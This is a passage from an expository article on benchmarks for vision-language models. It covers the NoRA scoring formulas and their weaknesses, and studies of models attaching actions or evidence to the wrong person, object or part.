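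If action alignment is 0.9 and factual grounding is 0.8, then

R = (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.44)^(1/3) = 0.68

Had the model cited the steam and the child and connected them properly, binding might have been 0.9. With the other two scores unchanged, R would then be

R = (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(1/3) = 0.87

The wrong support therefore lowers R by 0.19. But R alone doesn't show where the mistake is, because a model with perfect support and a less suitable action could also get 0.68. Finding the mistake requires looking at the three components separately.

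### When there are several actions

The worked example has one reference action and one model action, so there is only one way to pair them. Real clips have three or more reference actions, and models often propose several, so the program has to determine which proposed action to compare with which reference action.

NoRA also uses soft matching for binding by default. It matches each predicted action to its best reference action to calculate precision, and each reference action to its best predicted action to calculate recall. S is the harmonic mean of the two. Li and colleagues prefer this method because people divide up actions differently. For example, an annotator might write "stop and wait for the child to move", while a model lists "stop" and "wait until the child has gone" separately. Soft matching allows both of the model's actions to match the annotator's single action.

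The drawback is that a model can repeat itself without lowering its score. Suppose there are three reference actions, and the model proposes four versions of asking the adult to move the child. Each version has a binding score of 0.8 with the reference action it paraphrases and 0.2 with each of the other two. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4, so S is 0.53. S would be the same if the model proposed only one version.

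As a stricter check, Li and colleagues also report scores under one-to-one matching, which they call Hungarian matching after a method for assignment problems that H. W. Kuhn published in 1955. No action can appear in more than one pair, and the program chooses the set of pairs with the highest total. Leftover actions add nothing to the total but still count when the program divides by the size of the sets. In the example, only one of the four versions can pair with the reference action it paraphrases. Two others pair with waiting and walking round, at 0.2 each, and the fourth has no partner, so the total is 1.2.

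Li and colleagues have given this rule in two forms. In one, the program picks the pairs with the highest total binding and divides that total by the size of the larger set:

S = total binding / max(number of predicted actions, number of reference actions)

In the other, it picks the pairs whose actions are most similar in wording and meaning, then adds up their binding scores and divides by the average size of the two sets:

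S = 2 × total binding / (number of predicted actions + number of reference actions)

For the four versions, S falls from 0.53 under soft matching to 0.30 under the first formula, or 0.34 under the second. The second formula seems better suited to measuring binding because it pairs the actions before scoring how well the model supported them. Pairing them by binding score may match two different actions only because their reasons are similar.

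One-to-one matching is fairer when a model pads its list, but harsher when the model and the annotators divide the same actions differently. For example, if a model splits an annotator's single action into "stop" and "wait until the child has gone", one of those steps would be left unmatched. Reporting both scores shows how much a result depends on the matching method.

### Scoring the chosen action

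All the scores so far concern a model's whole set of actions. But a robot or an assistant eventually has to take one action, and Li and colleagues score that choice separately. The program finds the reference action most similar to the one the model committed to, then measures how similar the two are, how many of the local facts the model recovered, and how well the model supported its action.

The formula for support changes slightly here. In the set-level score, factual grounding covers all the facts in the scene, while the fact term in binding covers only those attached to a particular action. For the chosen action, both would measure the same local facts. If the program kept the fact term, a model that missed the child would lose marks once for poor fact recovery and again, for the same omission, within support. The program therefore drops the fact term and rescales the remaining weights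 so that they add up to 1. They currently add up to 0.80, so it divides each by 0.80:

support = 0.375 × reasons + 0.4375 × links + 0.1875 × norm category

With the kitchen values, support for the chosen action is 0.15 + 0.0875 + 0.1875, or 0.425. The similarity of the actions is still 0.9, but the facts score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because the model gets no credit for describing other parts of the scene. The geometric mean of these three numbers is 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the set-level score. The trivet mistake lowers the score more here because a good general description of the kitchen no longer offsets it.

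## What the NoRA score detects and what it misses

Links have the largest weight in NoRA's binding score, but an answer with wrong links won't necessarily score low. To test this, Li and colleagues damaged copies of the 190 human-annotated reference graphs in six ways and scored them as if they were models' answers. Because they knew what was wrong with each copy, they could check whether the right scores fell, and by how much.

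### Six ways to damage a correct graph

The table gives average scores over the 190 clips. The reasons column shows how closely the reasons match the reference, which affects the overall score only through binding.

| Graph | Actions | Facts | Reasons | Binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Reasons taken from another clip | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.299 | 0.577 | 0.830 |
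| Stock phrases in place of reasons | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.249 | 0.524 | 0.804 |
| Actions taken from other clips | 0.221 | 0.996 | 0.728 | 0.768 | 0.542 |
| Actions and reasons taken from other clips | 0.220 | 0.996 | 0.304 | 0.523 | 0.477 |
| Reasons moved to the wrong actions | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.603 | 0.662 | 0.867 |
| Facts swapped between actions | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.841 | 0.941 |

The overall score is easy to check by hand. When the right actions came with reasons from another clip, binding fell to 0.577 and the other two components stayed where they were:

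(0.995 × 0.996 × 0.577)^(1/3) = 0.830

Combining the averages doesn't always match the published score this exactly, because NoRA calculates an overall score for each clip and then averages those scores. For the graphs with borrowed actions, combining the averages gives 0.553, while the published score is 0.542.

All six kinds of damage lowered the overall score, and binding fell most when the reasons were wrong. But 0.830 is still a high score for an answer whose reasons come from a different video. Under the binding formula, the untouched facts contribute almost their full 0.20, and the reasons from the other video contribute roughly 0.09. The other 0.29 of the binding score must come from the links and the norm categories, which together can add at most 0.50. With only seven usual categories, a reason from another video will often have the right label by chance.

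Stock phrases score nearly as well as borrowed reasons. Li and colleagues replaced every reason with lines such as "This is safer" or "This respects others", and the overall score was still 0.804. A model that found the right facts and actions could therefore score well without explaining why a particular fact mattered.

### Unrelated actions still score 0.22

Actions taken from other clips have nothing to do with the scene, yet their action alignment is about 0.22. The similarity model probably assigns some similarity to any two short sentences about what to do next. Soft matching then raises the score further by comparing each action with the closest reference action.

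The practical floor for action alignment is therefore well above zero, and the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested score only between about 0.26 and 0.36. The floor for those models may not be exactly 0.22, since the borrowed actions came from annotators who had all followed the same writing instructions. Even so, an alignment of 0.30 is much closer to the score for irrelevant actions than it would be if the floor were zero.

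The overall score must also have a floor, but the six tests don't measure it, because every damaged graph keeps the correct facts. If borrowed facts matched about as well as borrowed reasons, which score 0.30, a completely irrelevant graph could well score above 0.2 overall.

Comparing the damaged graphs with real answers can also mislead, because the graphs copy the annotators' facts word for word, while a model has to describe the scene in its own words and loses marks for every difference. The graphs with only their facts intact score 0.477 and the best of the twelve models scores about 0.38, but this gap doesn't mean that the model's answers are worse than a list of facts with irrelevant advice attached. Li and colleagues warn against reading the overall score as a percentage of competence.

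Floors can be much higher than this. *GroundBench* (2026), a benchmark on what robots should do with objects, describes a companion evaluation in which a loose threshold let a baseline that ignored the image score 0.929. The researchers noticed the problem only when they compared their results with a constant answer.

### When the facts support the wrong reasons

Swapping facts between actions produces the trivet mistake without any other error. In the kitchen example, asking the adult to move the child would keep its proper reason, that a spill could scald the child, but the graph would link that reason to the trivet. It would link the steam and the child's position to the reasons for setting the pot down on the far side. All the facts would still be true and each action would keep its own reasons, but the facts would no longer support those reasons.

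This damage lowers binding from 0.998 to 0.841 but the overall score only from 0.996 to 0.941. The overall score falls less because of the cube root, which turns a 16% fall in binding into a fall of less than 6% when the other two components are unchanged. A reader who saw only the overall score would think the answer was nearly perfect.

The binding score fell less than one might expect. Reasons and norm categories, which this damage doesn't change, make up 0.45 of the score, so the facts and links must still have contributed about 0.39 of the remaining 0.55. Some of that credit is fair. Actions in the same scene often rest on the same facts (the steam and the child are also grounds for waiting), so a swap doesn't always put a fact in the wrong place, and the links from reasons to actions are still correct. But some of the credit probably comes from chance similarity between sentences about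 the same kitchen.

Moving whole reasons to the wrong actions has a larger effect, lowering binding to 0.662 and the overall score to 0.867. A model would make this mistake if it asked the adult to move the child because the trivet will protect the table.

Binding is therefore the number to check for faults of this kind, but other faults also lower it. When Li and colleagues replaced only the actions, binding fell to 0.768, lower than when they swapped the facts. The program probably paired many of the unrelated actions wrongly before comparing their support. Low binding is thus clearer evidence of bad support when action alignment is high.

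### What changes the ranking

Li and colleagues tried four similarity models before choosing stsb-roberta-base. Two convert each sentence separately into a list of numbers and compare the lists. The other two, including stsb-roberta-base, process both sentences together, which is slower but often more accurate. All four ranked the VLMs in the same order. On individual comparisons, stsb-roberta-base's scores agreed best with those of GPT-5.4, the reference scorer. Human ratings would have been better evidence, especially because GPT-5.4 also converts the answers into graphs.

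A similarity model may miss a small edit that changes what a sentence means. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes a test that automatically negates sentences, swaps who does what to whom, or replaces words with their opposites. "The adult is watching the child" and "the child is watching the adult" contain the same words, but only the first suggests that the adult will react in time. NoRA's damage tests replace or move whole sentences, so they don't show whether its scorer would detect such small edits.

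The exact weights in the formulas matter little. Li and colleagues tried five other settings, four with different weights inside binding and one that gave shared wording more weight in text similarity. The ranking of the models stayed the same each time. The last setting changed scores the most, by 0.021 on average and 0.027 at most, evidently in much the same direction for every model.

The choice between soft and one-to-one matching matters far more. The rank correlation between the two sets of overall scores is 0.55, where 1 means the same order. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 stay first and second, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from seventh to third. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, falls from fourth to last as its score drops from 0.340 to 0.221.

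Much of the disagreement comes from that one model. Without it, the published scores of the other eleven have a rank correlation of 0.75. The models ranked fourth to ninth on the soft score are also within 0.007 of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in each score, so their order is not very informative.

The size of Qwen3-VL-30B's drop doesn't show whether the model repeated itself or divided actions more finely than the annotators did. Someone would have to read the answers to find out. For a given model, the two rules mostly give high scores to the same clips. Their correlation across clips ranges from 0.66 for GPT-5.1 to 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

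### What a comparison of texts can't check

NoRA scores an answer without using the video. The human audit of GPT-5.4's conversions of answers into graphs was also limited to the text. For each item in a graph, the auditors had to find a supporting quotation in the model's answer, and they were told not to judge whether the item was true of the scene. A false fact would therefore pass the audit if GPT-5.4 had copied it faithfully from the answer.

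The NoRA score doesn't show which person or object a model was referring to. Suppose a kitchen has two children in it, one at the table and one sitting safely by the door. A model writes "there is a small child nearby", referring to the one by the door. The sentence is a fair match for the annotator's fact about the child at the table, so the model gets credit for evidence it may have missed. Asking the model to mark the child in the image would show which one it was referring to.

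### Scoring evidence by its place in the image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from NoRA's, introduced ViEBench, a benchmark that scores where a model looks. It has 200 high-resolution images, each with a multiple-choice question about a detail that takes up less than 1% of the image on average. Experts drew a box around each detail. Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image before answering, and ViEBench compares the part they choose with the experts' box. A model counts as looking in the right place if the overlap covers more than half of either the box or the chosen area.

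ViEBench then checks the answer, which separates two failures that an accuracy score would hide. On the harder half of the questions, which require reasoning as well as recognition, the model DeepEyes zoomed in every time and got 60% right. On 33% of these questions, more than half of the ones it got right, it answered correctly after zooming in on the wrong place. Another model, Mini-o3, found the right place but gave the wrong answer on 28% of the questions. In a published example of this second failure, Pixel Reasoner zoomed in on the right child but said the child was sitting when the child was standing.

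ViEBench's location score could also reward a strategy that singles out no part of the image, because a model that "zoomed in" on the entire image would cover the whole box and pass. A model that looks in the wrong place but answers correctly may not have guessed, since it has also seen the full image.

*CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to video, where evidence can involve several people or objects at different times. It has 2,066 questions about 1,015 videos. One question is why a woman stopped, and the evidence is that a child bent down and the woman waited. For each piece of evidence, the model has to give start and end times, a short explanation, and boxes that follow the person or object from second to second.

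CaST-Bench also tests whether its reference evidence is needed, which NoRA doesn't do. According to the *CaST-Bench* supplement, the instructions for generating questions required every piece of evidence to be decisive, so that hiding it would make the question unanswerable or leave more than one possible answer. Zhang and colleagues then blanked out all the evidence in each video and discarded any question a VLM could still answer correctly. Only 40% of the original questions passed this and the other checks. This test shows that the evidence is needed as a whole, but some individual pieces could still be unnecessary.

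GPT-5 chose the right answer out of six options on 46.3% of the questions, compared with 91.9% for people. It gave a right answer with adequately located evidence on 12.7% of the questions, which Zhang and colleagues call the faithful answer rate. On 32.9%, the spurious answer rate, it gave a right answer but none of its evidence was in the right place at the right time. A faithful answer is a correct one accompanied by correct evidence, but that evidence may not have produced the answer.

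These location scores may understate the models' ability. Tracking a moving person with boxes is difficult, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might notice the right thing but fail to express where it was. However, the models did miss useful evidence. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence, with any hints about the answer removed, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 71.9%. It still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so finding the evidence wasn't its only difficulty.

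*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) offers a method for checking a separate question, whether a cited fact is true of the image at all. The method takes an image and a written claim, and decides whether the image supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. One language model splits the claim into simple facts, and two VLMs judge the claim in several ways, both as a whole and through its parts. A small classifier combines their verdicts. The method was right 80.3% of the time on a standard test set.

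The method then takes a phrase from a VLM's explanation and has an object detector draw a box around whatever the phrase describes. For the claim that a skater is being photographed, the detector marked the evidence against it, a person on a bicycle. The researchers could check 82.1% of their sample against boxes that other people had drawn for phrases in the images' captions, and the detector's top box was correct in 83.7% of those cases. The human-drawn boxes show where a person or object is, but not whether it is the right evidence for the claim, so Vethiappan and colleagues call the result an approximation.

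NoRA could use something similar to reject facts that aren't true of the video, but checking each fact separately would be risky. When Vethiappan and colleagues had the VLMs judge each fact in isolation instead of the whole claim, this corrected 468 wrong verdicts but introduced 644 new errors. For example, "The adult's hands are free" is hard to check if another adult is washing up and it's unclear which one the model meant.

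None of these three designs scores a choice of action. ViEBench and CaST-Bench score answers to questions with one correct option, and Atomic Visual Entailment judges a claim someone else wrote. Some CaST-Bench questions are about what will happen next, but predicting what a person in a video will do is different from choosing an action. A box also can't show why its contents matter, so a model could mark the child correctly and still give a bad reason for moving them.

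Other tests come closer to linking evidence with action. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) includes a driving test that gives full credit only if a model names the right key objects and makes the right driving decision. A judge model extracts both from the text of the driving model's reasoning, so the test, like NoRA, doesn't check where the objects are. *GroundBench* tests whether models can identify which part of an object matters, locate it, and predict what happens if a robot acts on it. When the models had to find the part themselves, none of the eight beat a constant answer that ignored the image. All eight beat it once the prompt named the part, and their accuracy in choosing the action rose by 0.32 to 0.63. Some of that gain may come from the name itself, since a word like "button" suggests pushing.

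## Choosing an action that fits the wrong person or object

A model can choose an action that suits the scene but is for the wrong person. Suppose that in the kitchen scene it chooses "lift the child away from the table" for the camera wearer. The child is in danger and somebody should move them, but the wearer is holding a pot of hot food, and only the adult has free hands.

*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) classes an answer as a misbinding if it is wrong for the person or object in question but true of another of the same kind in the image. For example, if a model wrongly calls a man's jacket green, the error is a misbinding if the man beside him wears green and an ordinary mistake if nobody does.

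Several research groups have tested models for the same error, matching an action to the wrong person or object. Their tests cover this matching, which comes before justifying the action, and none scores a full justification with facts and reasons. If a model matches the action wrongly, citing true facts doesn't make its answer right. For example, the fact that the adult's hands are free is no reason for the wearer to lift anyone.

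### Roles that only one person can hold

*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which action in a scene it should take itself. The benchmark has 1,000 items built from 440 photographs. In each item, one option suits someone standing where the camera is, and two describe what other people in the photograph are doing. Of these items, 382 also have a fourth option, which fits the activity but would require standing somewhere else.

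One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The options are:

- watching the batter from deep in the outfield, as a defender
- crouching behind the plate with a glove, as the catcher
- holding the bat ready, as the batter
- leaning forward behind the plate to judge the pitch, as the umpire

The catcher and the batter are already in the scene, and the outfield is far from the camera, so the only role left is the umpire. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, chose to bat, which fits the batter rather than the umpire.

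The prompt has the model imagine being physically present and seeing the scene with its own eyes. It also rules out any action that requires walking, moving elsewhere or waiting for a turn. It doesn't specify who the model is, and a photographer could have the same view. The umpire is therefore the right answer only because it is the best of the four options.

Copying another person's action isn't always a mistake. If someone in a kitchen is drying dishes, picking up a second towel may be a good idea. Jung and colleagues therefore used roles that only one person can hold at a time, such as the batter at the plate, where copying makes no sense.

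The researchers also avoided photographs that show the viewer's own hands or feet, because in head-camera video a model can often work out what the wearer is doing from the hands alone. When they turned a first-person image upside down, a model gave nearly the same answer about the wearer's action, although nobody could have had that view. Excluding such photographs keeps a model from relying on the hands, but it also removes evidence that a real head-mounted camera would usually supply.

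### How often models copy someone else

One human annotator, who answered 200 of the items in EgoGapBench, scored 94.5%. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, scored 66.1%. Five of the models scored below the roughly 30% expected from random guessing.

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was passive, such as watching or listening, but only 50.9% when it was active. The human annotator scored 97.1% and 93.2%. Jung and colleagues conclude that recognising a situation and choosing what to do in it are separate abilities. The gap could also be partly explained by the fact that almost anyone near a scene can watch it. A model can therefore pick the passive option without working out where it stands, but it needs to know this to choose the umpire's action.

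The four-option items test whether models favor other people's actions in particular or any action that fits the activity. GPT-4o chose one of the two visible people's actions 73.0% of the time and the action from the wrong position 7.3% of the time. Even allowing for the two options of the first kind, that is a strong preference for what someone is already doing. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, didn't show this preference. It chose one of the two visible actions 21.5% of the time, or about 11% each, and the wrong-position action 12.8% of the time. It still made many errors on these items, but it doesn't seem especially prone to copying.

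The idea for the benchmark came from a pilot on EgoNormia, the multiple-choice test of social norms in first-person video. Jung and colleagues selected 543 questions in which someone other than the camera wearer was doing something, and replaced the "None" option with that person's action. In one scene, the new option was to grind a joint on a handrail support. As a control, they replaced "None" with an action from another video chosen at random.

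| Fifth option | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: chose fifth option | Gemini 3 Flash: accuracy | Gemini 3 Flash: chose fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 56.7% | 11.0% | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| Action from a random video | 57.5% | 10.1% | 62.6% | 9.8% |
| Action of another person in this video | 42.4% | 35.0% | 32.4% | 51.6% |

The control shows that adding an action from a random video has little effect. But such an action will usually look out of place, so the models could have been choosing whatever suited the scene. Some of these "errors" may also have been reasonable, since helping with the handrail could be the right thing to do. EgoGapBench addresses the first problem with its wrong-position options and the second with its one-person roles.

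### Training helps models avoid copying

Jung and colleagues trained five open-weight models on 5,272 examples from existing first-person datasets. This lowered their average accuracy on EgoGapBench from 29.9% to 18.2%. Google's Gemma 4, previously the best of the five, fell from 51.7% to 18.4%. On EgoThink, a test of understanding first-person scenes, their average score barely changed.

Jung and colleagues suggest that the first-person data let the models rely on visible hands. The models may also have learned a related habit of answering with the most prominent action, since in head-camera footage that is usually the wearer's own. Given a photograph of a baseball game, a model with this habit would choose the batter's action.

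Training on EgoGapBench's own data had the opposite effect. The researchers set aside roughly 170 items made from some of the photographs and trained the same five models on them, with short rationales written by a language model. All five improved, and Qwen3.5 rose from 29.0% to 75.2%.

A gain that large from so few examples looks more like learning a rule than learning to take up a viewpoint. The obvious rule is to avoid whatever a visible person is doing. The errors on the four-option items can be used to test this roughly. A model that avoids both visible people's actions has two options left, the right one and the one from the wrong position. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published percentages, show how often the model chose correctly between those two.

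| Model | Chose a visible person's action, before | After | Correct when it avoided those actions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 69.4% | 14.9% | 79% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 | 35.3% | 31.7% | 76% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.4% | 34.3% | 74% | 72% |
| InternVL3.5 | 74.6% | 53.8% | 89% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 | 77.8% | 51.3% | 80% | 77% |

Copying fell for every model, but the ability to tell the right position from the wrong one, if anything, got slightly worse. The before and after figures come from different sets of questions, so small differences mean little, but the results don't suggest that the models got better at identifying their own position.

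Instructing the models in the prompt not to choose an action that another person was performing also helped, raising Qwen3.5 to 57.1% and Gemma 4 to 70.6% without any training. These models could evidently recognise other people's actions well enough to avoid choosing many of them, but didn't do so without the instruction.

The models also had to give a rationale of up to 25 words with every answer, but only the chosen option affects the score. Reading the rationales could show whether a model that chose batting had misidentified itself as the batter or just picked the most striking action.

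### Telling two people apart

A model can also confuse two people when neither is the viewer. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,701 multiple-choice questions about film clips, based on an existing dataset that records what each person is doing in every second. Two of its five tests, with 2,194 questions in total, concern what a single person did, such as whether they stood up or sat down.

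The most relevant test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each clip shows one person in a red box and another in a blue box, and the model has to choose what the person in the blue box is doing. One of the three wrong options is always the red person's action. Among the models that answered all 2,000 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, at 67.7%. On a sample of 250 questions, people scored 92.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 76.0%.

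If a model's wrong answers were spread evenly, a third of them would name the red person's action. The share was higher for 13 of the 16 models in this analysis, reaching 53.4% for VideoLLaMA3-7B. Three of the 13 were within five percentage points of a third, so the count overstates how consistent the pattern is.

In the same results, confusing the two people accounts for less than half of Qwen3.5-27B's errors. A model that recognised both actions perfectly but couldn't tell who was doing which would name the red person's action every time it was wrong. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 45.0% of its errors, or about 15% of all questions.

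Faure and colleagues also tried the test on volleyball videos, with 500 automatically generated questions and three models. Only 16.0% to 23.9% of the wrong answers named the other person's action, less than guessing would produce. Nobody checked these questions as carefully as the film ones, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the pattern holds for every kind of video.

The coloured boxes make the task easier than it would be in ordinary use, where people say "the woman on the left". When Faure and colleagues replaced the boxes with such descriptions, the five models they tested lost between 1 and 7 points of accuracy. The models lost 10 to 19 points when given the person's coordinates as numbers. Some of what looks like confusion about people is therefore difficulty with how the person is identified in the question.

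In the hardest of the five tests, models had to say which of two people was watching someone. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 47.2%, compared with 89.6% for people. In the kitchen, a model this poor at reading gaze could hardly be trusted to say whether the adult is watching the child, which affects whether the wearer needs to call out.

First-person video has no box marking the camera wearer. *Ego-Grounding for Personalized Question-Answering in Egocentric Videos* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,012 questions about the wearer's own actions and belongings. GPT-5 answered 46.1% correctly, and people 84.7%. In one video, the wearer leaves a red rag on a steering wheel. Every model could identify the wearer's rag while it was in view, but all of them got it wrong after it had gone out of view and another person appeared with a similar one. These questions test recognition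 and memory, but a model that loses track of whose rag is whose will also give bad advice about which one to pick up.

### Reaching for the usual object

For a robot, the equivalent mistake is to pick up the wrong object. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four systems that control robot arms, two of them vision-language-action models (VLAs). They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The two VLAs behaved similarly on real robots.

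The instruction did have some effect. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence cut one VLA's success rate on its original tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the newly requested object from the systems' internal states using simple classifiers, but that information rarely determined what the arm reached for. Robot training data often pairs each scene with a single task, so a robot can do well by learning what people usually want in that scene.

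*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model with this habit can't get a full score. Each scene contains several objects that the robot could pick up, and only the instruction determines which one is right. The benchmark also scores reaching for the right object separately from lifting it. One VLA, GR00T N1.7, often reached the right object but failed to lift it, and a plain success rate would have counted these attempts the same as wrong choices.

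### Naming the part of an object

A model can also choose an action that fits the wrong part of the right object. Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, showed eight VLMs pictures of 19 objects, including cameras, ovens and remote controls, and asked what motion a robot should apply. Pushing was the right answer for eight of the objects, but the models gave it in only one of their 64 answers for those objects.

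For the cameras, the answer key gave the action for a button, but the models described how to pick up the camera. The question never mentioned taking a photograph, so their answers were sensible and are weak evidence of a mistake. Once the prompt named the part, every model gave "push" for at least seven of the eight objects, which accounts for most of the 0.32 to 0.63 gain in accuracy. Sattigeri took this to mean that the models could choose the right action for each part but had trouble finding the right part.

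In a follow-up, *GroundBench*, Sattigeri tested whether the part's name itself reveals the action. The test gave three OpenAI models the part's name and its location separately for the same 19 objects.

| Information given with the image | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Object's name and part's location | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Object's name and part's name | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
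| Object's name, part's name and location | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Always giving the commonest action | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Models given only a part's location never did better than always giving the same answer, even though they repeated the location almost exactly. They did better only when given the part's name. In this set of objects, the name alone determines the action, since every part labelled as a button is for pushing and every hinged door is for pulling.

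Sattigeri then removed the images. Given the part's name but no picture, GPT-5 got 17 of the 19 objects right, compared with 13 with the picture. GPT-4o mini did worse without the picture when it was given both the name and the location, dropping from 16 to 9. With 19 objects and one answer per prompt, either change could be partly luck. But much of the original gain could plausibly have come from matching words to actions.

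Another control kept the image but named a different part of the same object. For example, a model asked about a washing machine's door after a question about one of its buttons should switch from "push" to "pull". Across 74 such pairs from 32 objects, GPT-5 gave the right action for the newly named part 86% of the time and the original part's action 7% of the time, so it was not just giving each object's usual action. It failed on all nine pairs where the original part needed pushing and the new one needed lifting, though it hardly ever answered "lift" anywhere.

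This control still can't show that GPT-5 looked at the part, because the model may be able to infer the new action from the new name, just as it could infer the old action from the old name. Sattigeri didn't run the control without images. A stricter version would use parts with the same name that need different actions, such as one door that swings open and another that slides, so that the model would have to look at the door to answer.

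## Reading the facts correctly and still deciding wrongly

A model can describe a scene correctly and then give an answer that conflicts with its own description. For example, it might report that the wearer's hands are full and still advise lifting the child. Better perception wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the model has already identified the relevant fact.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, call it a process failure when a model extracts all the evidence its decision depends on from an image but gives an answer that doesn't follow from that evidence. If some of the evidence is missing, they call the failure perceptual. A process failure is close to a binding failure, but the term covers answers to questions as well as actions, and the model doesn't have to cite any facts.

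A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the facts or read them correctly and still decided wrongly. Researchers therefore ask the model about the relevant facts separately, or change the prompt and see which changes improve the answer.

### Several cars and one answer

Dai and colleagues began by writing 457 questions like "What color is the car?" about photographs that show several cars of different colours. The photographs came from COCO, a widely used image dataset. They asked each of five models at least 100 of these questions. A model got credit for listing the possibilities or asking which car the user meant, but not for naming a single colour. Without further instructions, the models gave a single answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

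The researchers then tried three changes:

- The model had to list every candidate it could see before answering.
- The photograph had marks on the candidates, but the prompt gave no procedure for using them.
- The photograph had the same marks, and the prompt set out three steps: inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, and decide whether to answer, list the options or ask.

The table shows how often each model handled the ambiguous questions correctly.

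| Model | No change | Listing first | Marks only | Marks and three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

For every model except Gemini, marking the objects made little difference, while adding the three steps raised the score to at least 87%. The models still answered directly at least 99% of the time when a photograph contained only one candidate, so the steps didn't just make them ask every time.

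Gemini did much better with just the marks or just the list. On a second collection of photographs, it did worse with the three steps (61%) than with the list (71%).

The best evidence for a process failure is that the four other models still gave a single answer to between 48.9% and 85.0% of the questions in the listing condition, which made them look for the candidates before answering.

However, a single answer may be a reasonable guess at what the user meant. When a photograph contains several cars, people often say "the car" to mean the nearest one. A model that lists a red car and two blue ones, then answers "red", may have used all its evidence and decided the user meant the nearest car. Knowing how often people give a single answer to the same questions would help.

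The three steps don't settle this, because they may also change how the model interprets the task. A prompt that mentions judging whether only one candidate fits, and offers asking as an option, makes it clear that a question is an acceptable reply, while the marks do not. GPT-5.4-mini's jump from 0.7% to 88.8% could therefore come from better use of the evidence, a better idea of what kind of answer the researchers wanted, or both.

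I suspect much of it is the latter. We could check this by comparing photographs where one car dominates with photographs where all the cars are equally prominent. A model guessing at the user's meaning should give a single answer more often when one car dominates.

A sensible guess can still cause trouble when someone acts on it. If two children are in the kitchen, "move the child" could send the adult to the wrong one. The model may have linked the danger to the right child but failed to say which one it meant.

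### Deciding what stage an activity has reached

Dai and colleagues' main benchmark, VPAC-Bench, avoids this ambiguity by testing whether a model can tell what stage an activity has reached. It covers nine kinds of activity, including sport, cleaning, assembly and traffic. The photographs show moments near a change of stage, such as when a tool is about to touch an object or a job is almost finished.

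The stage of the task often determines the right action. The wearer may need the adult's help while carrying the pot, but not once the pot is safely on the far side of the table. People can also find these boundaries hard to judge. When two annotators labelled the same 120 examples, they agreed on 86% of the labels.

The researchers also wrote a prompt called State-Relevance-Target, or SRT, which has three steps:

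1. **State:** pick out the visible details that could affect the decision.
2. **Relevance:** keep only the relations between them that separate the possible answers.
3. **Target:** commit only to an answer that the remaining evidence supports.

In the skiing example, the first step picks out two skiers, their equipment and any signs of motion. The second keeps the skiers' posture and contact with the skis, and discards the number of tracks and the brand of a backpack. Since nothing shows strong movement, the third step concludes that the skiers are still getting ready.

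This general version hardly helped. Across the four main kinds of activity, the five models averaged 40.8% with it and 40.3% without it. The best of five ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompts reached 46.6%. When the prompt also named the stage distinction that mattered in each photograph, the average rose to 73.4%.

The next table gives averages for three of the models on two kinds of activity. "Physical change" means a change in an object's physical state.

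| Prompt | Physical change | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 29.4% | 44.4% |
| Visual evidence only | 51.1% | 45.6% |
| General SRT | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| SRT, model picks the distinction | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| SRT with the wrong distinction | 26.7% | 30.5% |
| SRT with the right distinction | 86.1% | 85.0% |

The right distinction narrows the answer to two neighbouring stages and shows which evidence to check. If the distinction is between preparing and working, for example, the model needs to check whether the tool has touched the object.

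Dai and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving models the two possible stages without the description of what to check. On physical changes, this raised the five-model average from 26.3% to 55.7%, and adding the description raised it to 76.7%. But choosing at random between two stages would score 50%, so the first gain doesn't show much understanding. On traffic scenes, the two stages alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 47.1% to 43.3%, while the full prompt raised it to 71.2%.

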